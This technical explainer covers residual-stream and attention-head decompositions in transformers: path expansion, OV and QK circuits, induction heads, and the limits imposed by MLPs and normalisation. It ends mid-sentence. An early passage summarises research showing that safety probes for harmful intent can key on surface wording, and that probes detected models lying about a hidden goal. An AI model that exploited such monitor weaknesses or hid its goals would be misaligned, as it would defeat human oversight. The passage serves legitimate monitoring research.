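# Residual-stream and attention-head decompositions: locating token-level and contextual computation in transformers

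## Tokens, context and the parts of a transformer

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each piece, and each layer adds another vector to it. Because the result is a sum, researchers can separate it into terms and ask which component contributed each term, and whether that term depends only on the piece of text at that position or also on the text around it. This analysis is called residual-stream decomposition. Attention-head decomposition is the part that covers attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and much of their vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues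 (2021).

Safety monitoring is one practical reason to separate token-level from contextual information. Engineers train probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to try to detect contextual properties such as harmful intent. But if a vector holds both the wording and its meaning in context, a probe can succeed on the wording alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that told malicious prompts from harmless ones with more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these prompts, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the false positive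 rate was 40–80%.

That is a risk, but it does not always happen. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence, reports stress tests in which deception probes fired on harmless sarcasm and recitation. But *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained only on contextual falsehoods still detected models lying about a hidden goal. Their median AUC over eight such models was about 91%, where AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. A score based on the model's own self-report did about as well. Researchers have to check whether a given probe detects a keyword or an intention, which requires knowing where each kind of information is located in the model.

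### The architecture

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words and names are split into pieces. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each of them, and the model starts by looking up the vector $x_i^0 = W_E[t_i]$ for the token $t_i$ at position $i$. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position, while many later models feed position into the attention step instead. The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream at position $i$, and the layers only add to it.

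Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of teaching notes, describe a head's work at one position as a loop over the tokens so far: read each token's vector, weight it, and write the result into the present one. The weights come from queries and keys. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the present position. From every position $j$ up to and including the present one, it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

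$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The head then takes the sum of the values, weighted by these weights, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream.

In the text "The steep bank was", the scaled scores at the word "bank" might be 0 for "The", 2 for "steep" and 1 for "bank", which give weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. "Was" gets no weight because the sum stops at position $i$, the position of "bank". In practice, "decoder-only" means that later words cannot help settle the meaning of "bank" at "bank" itself.

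The other part of the layer is the feed-forward layer or MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ projects the vector into a larger space, often four times as large, whose coordinates are the layer's neurons. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; the original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. $W_2$ projects the result back to the original space. The model applies the same MLP to each position separately.

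In close to the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one whole layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} W_V^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = \hat{x}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{x}_i^{\ell})$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The index $j$ appears only in the attention line. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and everything else happens within one column of the computation.

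After the last layer $L$, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector $x_i^L$ into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since $x_i^L$ is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, the logits are also a sum, and multiplying each component's output by $W_U$ gives its contribution to each score.

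These equations omit normalisation. The model rescales the vector to a standard size before each part reads the stream, and once more before the unembedding. Elhage et al. and Barez et al. both fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices. For a fixed input, this leaves one scaling factor per position, so the contributions still add. But that factor depends on the whole vector. When the context adds a lot to the stream, the embedding makes up a smaller share of what the next component reads, so raw contributions from two different inputs are not strictly comparable.

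Current models vary the design of attention and MLPs. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 sends each position's vector to a few of many alternative MLPs. The Pythia models compute attention and MLP from the same input instead of one after the other. None of these changes lets an MLP read a vector from another position.

### Position-wise operations and token-level information

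An MLP processes each position separately, but its input also carries information from other positions. In layer 20, for example, twenty rounds of attention have already added such information to the vector the MLP receives. The MLP's position-wise equation therefore doesn't imply that it deals only with the token and leaves context to attention.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, by splitting each MLP's input into the token's embedding and everything added since. The embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the length of the rest grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. Balogh calls the rest the contextual contribution, which slightly overstates the role of context, because the rest also includes whatever earlier MLPs computed from the embedding alone.

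In the same work, Balogh trained classifiers to predict at which positions a simple linear map could replace the MLP. At layer 23, the contextual part of the vector predicted this about as well as the whole vector did (AUC 0.605 against 0.609), and the embedding did worse (0.567). All three scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they are only weak evidence that context is the main predictor of when the MLP's nonlinearity matters.

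Even the first MLP in a model can depend on context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that certain first-layer heads in GPT-2 small behave approximately like linear summaries of the surrounding text, which the first-layer MLP then takes as input. Using the weights and a single calibration text, the method finds hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the passage.

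The literature's labels add to the confusion. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes a model that splits its residual stream into a "token stream", which only attention updates, and a "context stream", which only MLPs update. In the model's standard form, the token stream, despite its name, fills up with information from other tokens.

### Three definitions of "token-level"

So the word needs a definition, and researchers use at least three.

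One is by path. A contribution is token-level if every step from the embedding to the point of measurement stays at the present position. Elhage and colleagues write such terms as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes \dots$, where the identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ maps each position to itself. The plainest case is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, with scores $W_U W_E$. Those scores can depend on nothing but the present token, so the best they can do is to encode which token tends to come next, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". (Path expansion multiplies a model out into all of its routes, this one included.)

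The definition is precise for linear steps but less so for others. A head may attend to its own position, which keeps the information in place, but the weight it puts there depends on the scores of the other tokens. In the invented example, replacing "steep" with a word that scores 0 raises the weight of "bank" on itself from 0.24 to 0.58. The problem is worse for an MLP, because its nonlinearity mixes the parts of its input and no portion of the output can be attributed cleanly to the embedding. Researchers therefore often settle for running the model on a single token, preceded by the marker that opens every text, and treat the result as what the token contributes by itself.

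Another definition is statistical. It averages the vectors at some layer over every occurrence of a token $t$ in a large corpus. The average $\bar{x}_t = \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid t_i = t]$ counts as token-level, and each vector's difference from it, $x_i - \bar{x}_t$, counts as contextual. This definition works however nonlinear the model is.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied a refined version to six models of 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words that occur both as noun and as verb, and nouns that occur both as subject and as object. Word identity explained 19–38% of the variation in a token's vector, grammatical class explained 1–3%, and 56–72% was specific to the context. The remaining 2–8% came from combinations of word and class, so it depends on both the token and its context and can't be assigned to either alone. For example, the vector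 for "walk" as a verb differs from what one would predict from "walk" in general plus verbs in general.

The remaining definition tests a component by replacing it with a table that has one row per vocabulary entry, so that its output can depend only on token identity. If the model's predictions don't get worse, the component's useful work was token-level, even if its original output varied with context. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models whose value vectors in the last third of the layers come from such tables. These models predicted held-out text slightly better than standard models did.

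In "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was", the vector at "bank" starts from the same row of $W_E$. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a word's single stored vector as roughly an average of its senses, weighted by how often each occurs, though this result comes from a theoretical model of word vectors, not from measurements on transformers. Attention can then add information from "steep" or "closed", which should move the first vector towards the riverbank sense and the second towards the financial one.

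By path, everything that separates the two vectors is contextual, since the inputs differ only in the preceding word.

A statistical definition classifies the two sentences differently. Suppose that nine in ten occurrences of "bank" in the corpus are financial. The average vector for "bank" then includes what words like "central" and "loan" usually contribute. The vector in "The closed bank was" is close to that average, so most of its financial content counts as token-level. The riverbank vector is far from the average, so its content counts as contextual, even though the same head may have done the same job in both sentences.

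Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure how much this matters. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they tried to predict the token's average vector at each layer in two ways. The first method ran the token alone. The second, their mean field, let each token attend to the others in the proportions typical of it across the corpus. The scores are cosine similarities with the true average (1 means the same direction), averaged over layers.

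| Model | Token run alone | Mean field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A token's average therefore includes much that the token picks up from the contexts it usually appears in, especially in Qwen. Part of the gap may instead arise because a lone token is an unusual input for a model trained on long texts. Either way, "by path" and "by average" are not interchangeable.

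Replacing a component's output at "bank" with a fixed row for that token can make the component look either contextual or token-level, depending on what the text requires next. If the continuation is "was slippery", replacing a component that had written the riverbank sense will worsen the prediction. If nothing later in the text depends on the sense, the replacement does no harm, even though the component's real output varied from sentence to sentence. The size of a term is a poor guide to whether it carries contextual computation. Adler and colleagues found that the correlation between where a head attends and what it picks up there adds very little to the average vectors, yet this small term carries context-specific computation.

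Whether a value vector counts as token-level or contextual information depends on the position being considered. In the models of He and colleagues, the late-layer value vector for "bank" is the same in both sentences, so it is token-level information at "bank". But when a head at "was" attends to "bank" and adds that vector to its own position, the result at "was" is contextual information, because it came from another token.

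### Local context

In both "bank" sentences, the deciding word comes immediately before "bank". Such cases are common enough to treat separately as local context, meaning the few tokens just before a position. Judged by the path the information takes, local context is contextual, because attention has to carry it between positions. But it resembles token identity in that it is short, recurs constantly in the training data, and could in principle be stored in a table with a longer key. For GPT-2, that table needs 50,257 rows if the key is one token and about 2.5 billion if it is two, most of them for pairs that no one will ever write. If the key were the entire preceding text, everything the model computes would count as a lookup, and there would be no distinction left between token-level and contextual computation.

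The simplest case is a word split into two tokens, which the model has to combine at the second one. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines 6,254 pairs of words that share their first token, where the model reconstructs one word and fails on the other. At the second token, the attention output in layer 1 is nearly the same across a pair (cosine 0.95). Swapping it from one run into the other closes only 1% of the gap between success and failure, while swapping the MLP output closes 53%. Attention brings in the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one. This combining step is a position-wise operation on local context, so neither "token-level" nor "contextual" describes it very well.

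Compound nouns behave in a similar way. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, by multiplying the vectors at the last token by the unembedding matrix. In the middle layers, each prompt alone gave only common words like "not" and "more". The difference between the two vectors gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 on. The specific words are not very reliable, since five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all showed the same distinction but produced almost entirely different words for it.

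In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) cut GPT-2 small's input down to the last few tokens and compared the resulting residual-stream vectors with the originals. Three tokens gave a generally adequate approximation throughout the network, including in deep layers. They measured this with cosine similarity, which overstates the match because residual-stream vectors share large common directions whatever the text. Adler and colleagues subtract the mean before measuring for that reason. Even allowing for this, the result suggests that a typical deep-layer vector reflects less of the distant text than one might expect.

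Depth still matters. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) searched for statistically distinctive directions in the residual streams of three small models and measured how much text each direction needs before it activates. The current token was often enough in shallow layers, but directions in deeper layers needed broader context. Dooms and Wilhelm's results at layer 8 of GPT-2 small are compatible with this. They tested a learned dictionary of directions on the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of the directions responded to none of them, and these showed the more interesting semantic behaviour.

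## The exact decomposition into paths

The definition of "token-level" by path follows from the architecture alone, without averaging over a corpus or retraining a model. Elhage and colleagues derived it for transformers small enough to multiply out completely, with no MLPs and at most two attention layers, usually of 12 heads each. Every logit in such a model is a sum of terms, one for each path, which runs either directly from the present token to the output or from some token through one or two particular heads. The derivation leaves out biases, which can be folded into the weights, and normalisation, which requires a correction later.

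### Separate heads

After $L$ attention layers, the vector at position $i$ is its embedding plus the output $o_i^{\ell,h}$ of every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$:

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h} o_i^{\ell,h}$$

Most code doesn't compute it that way. An attention layer usually stacks the result vectors of its heads, $r^1, \dots, r^H$, into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. But one can cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and then

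$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h} W_O^h\, r^h$$

Stacking the head outputs is faster to run, but writing them as a sum is easier to analyse because it shows that the heads in a layer work independently and each adds to the stream separately.

Layers affect each other only through the stream. When a later layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, it also multiplies whatever an earlier layer added through its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ therefore acts as a direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

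Nothing in the architecture encourages the residual stream to keep token information in some coordinates and contextual information in others. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, gives exactly the same model. Dimensions are also scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLPs so far have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading part of the stream and writing its negative. Another term in the sum can therefore cancel part of an embedding. The path terms are exact as contributions, but even a large contribution need not survive to the end.

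### What a head moves, and from where

Write $x$ for the whole stack of vectors, one per position. If $A$ is a matrix that mixes positions and $W$ is a matrix that acts on vectors, then $A \otimes W$ means doing both:

$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

When one such operation follows another, the position parts multiply together, and so do the vector parts: $(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = AB \otimes WV$. The rest of the derivation is mostly this rule applied repeatedly.

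A head first computes a value at each position, which is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V$. It then mixes the values across positions according to its attention weights, which is $A \otimes \mathrm{Id}$, and multiplies each result by its output matrix, which is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O$. Together:

$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

So $A$ moves information between positions, and the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, called the head's OV circuit, transforms each vector separately and in the same way at every position. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

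The attention scores simplify too. Before scaling, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Queries and keys have no fixed meaning by themselves, because rotating both together doesn't change any attention score. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the residual stream usually has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64. The QK and OV circuits are then 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a head can carry only a small part of a vector from one position to another.

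A head is still not a linear function of its input, because $A$ comes from a softmax over scores that depend on the tokens. Running the model twice gets around this. The first run records the attention pattern of every head, and the second run uses those recorded patterns regardless of the scores. With the patterns frozen, everything between the tokens and the logits is matrix multiplication, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens and the terms add up. The sum describes only one text, because the recorded patterns are no longer the right ones if a word changes.

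### No layers, then one

A transformer with no layers at all consists of the direct path alone:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The direct path alone can only approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another. In a larger transformer, the direct path doesn't have to match all of these statistics and tends to supply the part that the other paths miss.

With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors, and multiplying out the middle one gives a sum:

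$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

$$= \mathrm{Id} \otimes D \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes C^h, \qquad \text{with } D = W_U W_E \text{ and } C^h = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. Here, the paths are the direct path and one path through each head.

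The matrix $C^h$ shows how attending to each possible token changes the score of each possible next token. A second matrix, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Together they describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the present token and the token that follows it, with any text allowed between the first two. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text, one of these heads raises the score of "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset". Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, raising the probability of whatever token they attend to.

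The factored form produces a characteristic error. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit does not take the current token as input, the head also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", which makes phrases like "keep … in bay" more likely. The direct path could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came before.

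Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They find nothing mysterious about the algorithm, but it is far too large to keep in mind. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later showed a more serious difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer model with an MLP but no normalisation, so that each path is a fixed product of matrices, and looked at how it finishes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct-path weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight exists because 4,096 tokens have to share a 256-dimensional stream, so some connections arise as side effects of others that the model needs.

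"E" was not the top token on any single path. The top token was "Mrs" on the direct path, which in this model also includes the position, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" had the highest total because it scored fairly well on all three. Although the decomposition is exact here, the largest entry in one of its terms is noise.

### Two tokens worked through

Take a text of two tokens, A and then B, and a stream with two dimensions. A has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and B has $(0, 1)$. At B, a single head gives weight 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and its OV circuit is

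$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head adds $0.8 \times (2, 0) = (1.6, 0)$ from A and $0.2 \times (0, 0.5) = (0, 0.1)$ from B. If the output direction for some next token is $(1, 1)$, that token's logit is the sum of the two coordinates.

| Path | Vector added at B | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| B directly to the output | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| B through the head | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
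| A through the head | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Total | (1.6, 1.1) | 2.7 |

Both paths that start at B stay at B, so by path the token-level part is 1.1 and the contextual part is 1.6.

But the weight of 0.2 also depends on context, since the softmax divides a total weight of 1 between A and B. If B stood alone, the head would give it the full weight and add $(0, 0.5)$, and the logit would be 1.5. Putting A in front therefore raises the logit by 1.2, although the path from A contributes 1.6. The difference of 0.4 is the amount B's path through the head loses when most of the attention goes to A. The path sum, with its frozen attention weights, accounts for the logit in this particular run, while the comparison with B alone measures what the context changed. A researcher who runs B by itself to find its "own" contribution will therefore get 1.5, where the path sum gives 1.1.

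### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second attention layer adds another factor to the product. Writing $h_1$ for heads in the first layer and $h_2$ for heads in the second, and keeping $D$ and $C^h$ from the one-layer model, the expansion is

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes D \;+\; \sum_{h} A^h \otimes C^h \;+\; \sum_{h_1, h_2} A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$$

where the middle sum runs over the heads of both layers. With 12 heads in each layer there is 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) likens this to perturbation theory in physics: the later layer acts on the original input plus a disturbance from the earlier layer, and one keeps the two apart.

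A path through two heads behaves like a single head with attention pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. They call the way it arises V-composition, because the later head's values include what the earlier head wrote. Two heads that each attend one token back combine into a virtual head that brings information from two tokens back.

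The formula hides the other effect of depth. The pattern $A^{h_2}$ looks like a given, but the second-layer head computes it from a stream to which the first layer has already added. Write $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $u_i$ for everything the first layer has added there. The score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is then a sum of four terms:

$$(e_i + u_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + u_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} u_j$$

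The term $e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$ depends only on the two tokens, as in a one-layer model. In $u_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$, the query depends on what an earlier head moved to position $i$, which is Q-composition. In $e_i^\top W_{QK} u_j$, the key depends on what an earlier head moved to position $j$, which is K-composition. The last term, $u_i^\top W_{QK} u_j$, involves both. Unlike V-composition, which changes what a head moves, Q- and K-composition change which positions it moves information from, and no product of OV matrices can reproduce this effect.

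### Induction heads

K-composition makes induction heads possible, the best-known mechanism of these small models. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contained "steep bank" and has now reached "steep" again, the head raises the probability of "bank".

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, a first-layer head that attends from each position to the one before it. Suppose a text contains "steep bank" and later "steep" again. At "bank", the previous-token head adds a copy of "steep" to the stream. At the second "steep", the induction head in the next layer forms a query from that token. The key at "bank" now includes the copy of "steep", so the query and key match and the induction head attends to "bank". Its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit for "bank". If nothing in the text matches, the head attends to a marker at the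 start and adds almost nothing.

In the notation above, the match comes from the term $e_i^\top W_{QK} u_j$, where $u_j$ holds the token at position $j-1$. A one-layer model can't make this match because each key depends only on the token at its own position. It can copy "bank" after "steep" if "bank" is generally plausible there, but it can't detect whether "bank" followed "steep" earlier in the text.

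Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. No knowledge of which words usually follow which could help there, and the heads still attended to the right places. (Models that store positions in the stream can also build induction heads in another way, by matching positions. The ones in this experiment add position only to queries and keys.)

Induction heads complicate the split between token-level and contextual information. The value that an induction head moves from "bank" can start out purely token-level, as the embedding of "bank" passed through one OV circuit. But how strongly the head attends to "bank" depends on more context, namely the token before "bank" and the current token. The path through the OV circuit includes only "bank" and the head. The fact that "steep" preceded "bank" affects the output through the attention weight, which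 the path expansion treats as a fixed number.

### How much composition the two-layer model uses

To find out which paths matter, one can't simply delete a virtual head, since the model never computes it as a separate quantity. Elhage and colleagues found an indirect way of removing all paths above a given length:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place. The stream then holds only embeddings, so the loss measures the direct path alone.
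3. Run it again in the same way, but add the outputs saved in the previous run while saving the new ones. The stream now includes all paths through one head.
4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of paths of that length. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had a small effect. Most of the benefit beyond the direct path came from single heads, particularly those in the second layer.

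That result concerns only V-composition. The forced attention patterns come from a normal run, so they still include the effects of Q- and K-composition even when the residual stream contains only embeddings. A previous-token head could contribute almost nothing to the logits through its own path and still be necessary, because without it the induction heads would attend to the wrong positions. Virtual heads may also matter more in deeper models, which have many more of them.

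A second kind of evidence on composition needed a correction. The original paper included a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition the intended measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

minus the value expected for random matrices, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To save time, the code moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This leaves eigenvalues and traces unchanged but not the norm. For example, with

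$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the product $PQ$ is zero while $QP$ has norm 1.

The faulty diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The corrected diagram keeps that connection but shows more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, so the ablation result still holds. But describing the mechanism as one previous-token head and a few induction heads was too simple, even for a two-layer model without MLPs.

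### Where exactness ends

Freezing the attention patterns deals with the softmax. MLPs have no equivalent trick that leaves their internal computation intact. Path expansion works as far as the input of an MLP's neurons. In a one-layer model that input is

$$W_1 W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes W_1 W_{OV}^h W_E$$

before the nonlinearity, so one can say exactly how much the present token adds to a neuron's input and how much each attended token adds. Then the nonlinear function mixes them. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from the present token, 1 from the context and $-1$ from its bias. It outputs 1. With either input alone it would output 0. The output belongs to the combination, and any division of it between token and context is a convention.

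Turner and colleagues replaced their model's MLP with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret, and looked at a unit that activates on line breaks within blocks of code. Attention adds about as much to this unit's input at other whitespace tokens as it does at line breaks, but the direct path subtracts a lot at the other whitespace tokens, so the unit stays off there. The context provides evidence that the text is code, and the current token determines whether that evidence is enough to activate the unit. The unit's largest positive weights come from token positions, but they are misleading because the position inputs that arrive directly nearly cancel those that arrive through attention.

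At the other end of the MLP the algebra is simple again. The output matrix turns each neuron's activation into a vector, and for the last MLP in a model $W_U W_2$ gives the effect of every neuron on every logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a one-layer model with an MLP as

$$f(x) = x_n W_U + \mathrm{Attn}(x)\, W_U + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(x) + x_n\big)\, W_U$$

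in a notation with row vectors, where $x_n$ is the embedding at the last position. The attention output occurs twice, once as its own term and once inside the MLP, where nothing separates it from the embedding. The usual practice is to treat the MLP's output as a fresh term with a source of its own. The sum remains exact, but one of its terms no longer has a route back to single tokens.

Elhage and colleagues call their neglect of MLPs a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention-only models remain useful for experiments because they have no MLPs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) relies on the residual stream in these models being strictly a linear combination of embeddings and head outputs.

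Normalisation is a milder obstacle. Layer normalisation takes a vector $z$ with $d$ entries, subtracts their mean $\mu(z)$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each coordinate. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, multiplication by $M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of learned scales,

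$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\,\Gamma M z + \beta$$

If $z$ is a sum of contributions $c_1 + c_2 + \dots$, the logits become

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(z) = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\, W_U \Gamma M\, c_k \;+\; W_U \beta$$

The matrices $\Gamma$ and $M$ are the same for every input, so we can merge them into $W_U$. Only the number $\sigma(z)$ depends on the whole vector. If we hold it fixed at its value from the actual run, the contributions add up again. Many current models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

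In the two-token example, the stream at B is $(1.6, 1.1)$, with a root mean square of 1.373. RMSNorm reduces the logit from 2.7 to 1.97. The frozen sum assigns 0.73 of the 1.97 to the direct path, 0.07 to B through the head and 1.17 to A. If A's contribution is removed from the stream and the scale stays frozen, the logit falls by 1.17. If the scale is recomputed, the remaining vector $(0, 1.1)$ grows to $(0, 1.41)$ and the logit falls by only 0.55, to 1.41. The frozen sum therefore adds up to the correct logit but poorly predicts the effect of removing a term.

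After normalisation, the logit depends on the stream's direction but not its length, so a component that only lengthens the stream does not change the logit, yet the frozen sum still credits it. *READ* (2026) measured this effect in a video classifier that accumulates a residual stream in the same way. Between 32% and 44% of the readout direction lay along the stream, where a small change does not affect the logit. The paper's method instead credits each block with the change in the normalised logit when its output is added to the stream. In the two-token example, this method would give the whole head 0.55, compared with 1.24 from the frozen sum.

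Normalisation also occurs before every layer, so a path through two heads has two more scaling factors. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

Fine-tuning can also remove normalisation from a model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. This raised the largest model's loss by 0.03. In the resulting models, each component's contribution to the logits is its exact direct effect, with no need to freeze the normalisation scale. Findings from these models, however, apply to the originals only to the extent that fine-tuning left the computation unchanged.

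### Trillions of paths

Even without MLPs, listing the paths is practical only in very shallow models. At each layer a path either goes through one of the $H$ heads or passes the layer by, so $L$ layers give $(H+1)^L$ paths. Two layers of 12 heads give the 169 counted above. Twelve such layers, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 with its MLPs removed, give

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

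Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same expansion in *Attention is Not All You Need* some months before Elhage and colleagues, and counted the paths by length. There are $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. The 12-layer case has one direct path and 144 paths through a single head, and about 38% of all paths pass through a head in every layer.

Perhaps most of these paths can be ignored. Dong and colleagues proved that attention layers without the residual connection make the vectors at all positions converge to a common vector extremely fast as depth increases, provided the weights are not too large. A long path is such a chain of attention steps, so its output should be nearly the same at every position and of little use for telling tokens apart.

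They tested this by training small six-layer models to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points, then predicting from randomly chosen paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The direct path contained no useful information, presumably because each task requires looking at the other inputs. These are toy tasks, and a path that is useless by itself may still matter in combination with others. But the result agrees with the finding that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer language model.

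### Direct logit attribution

For large models, researchers therefore group the paths by the last component they pass through. If component $c$ adds the vector $o^c$ at the final position, its direct logit attribution for a next token $w$ is

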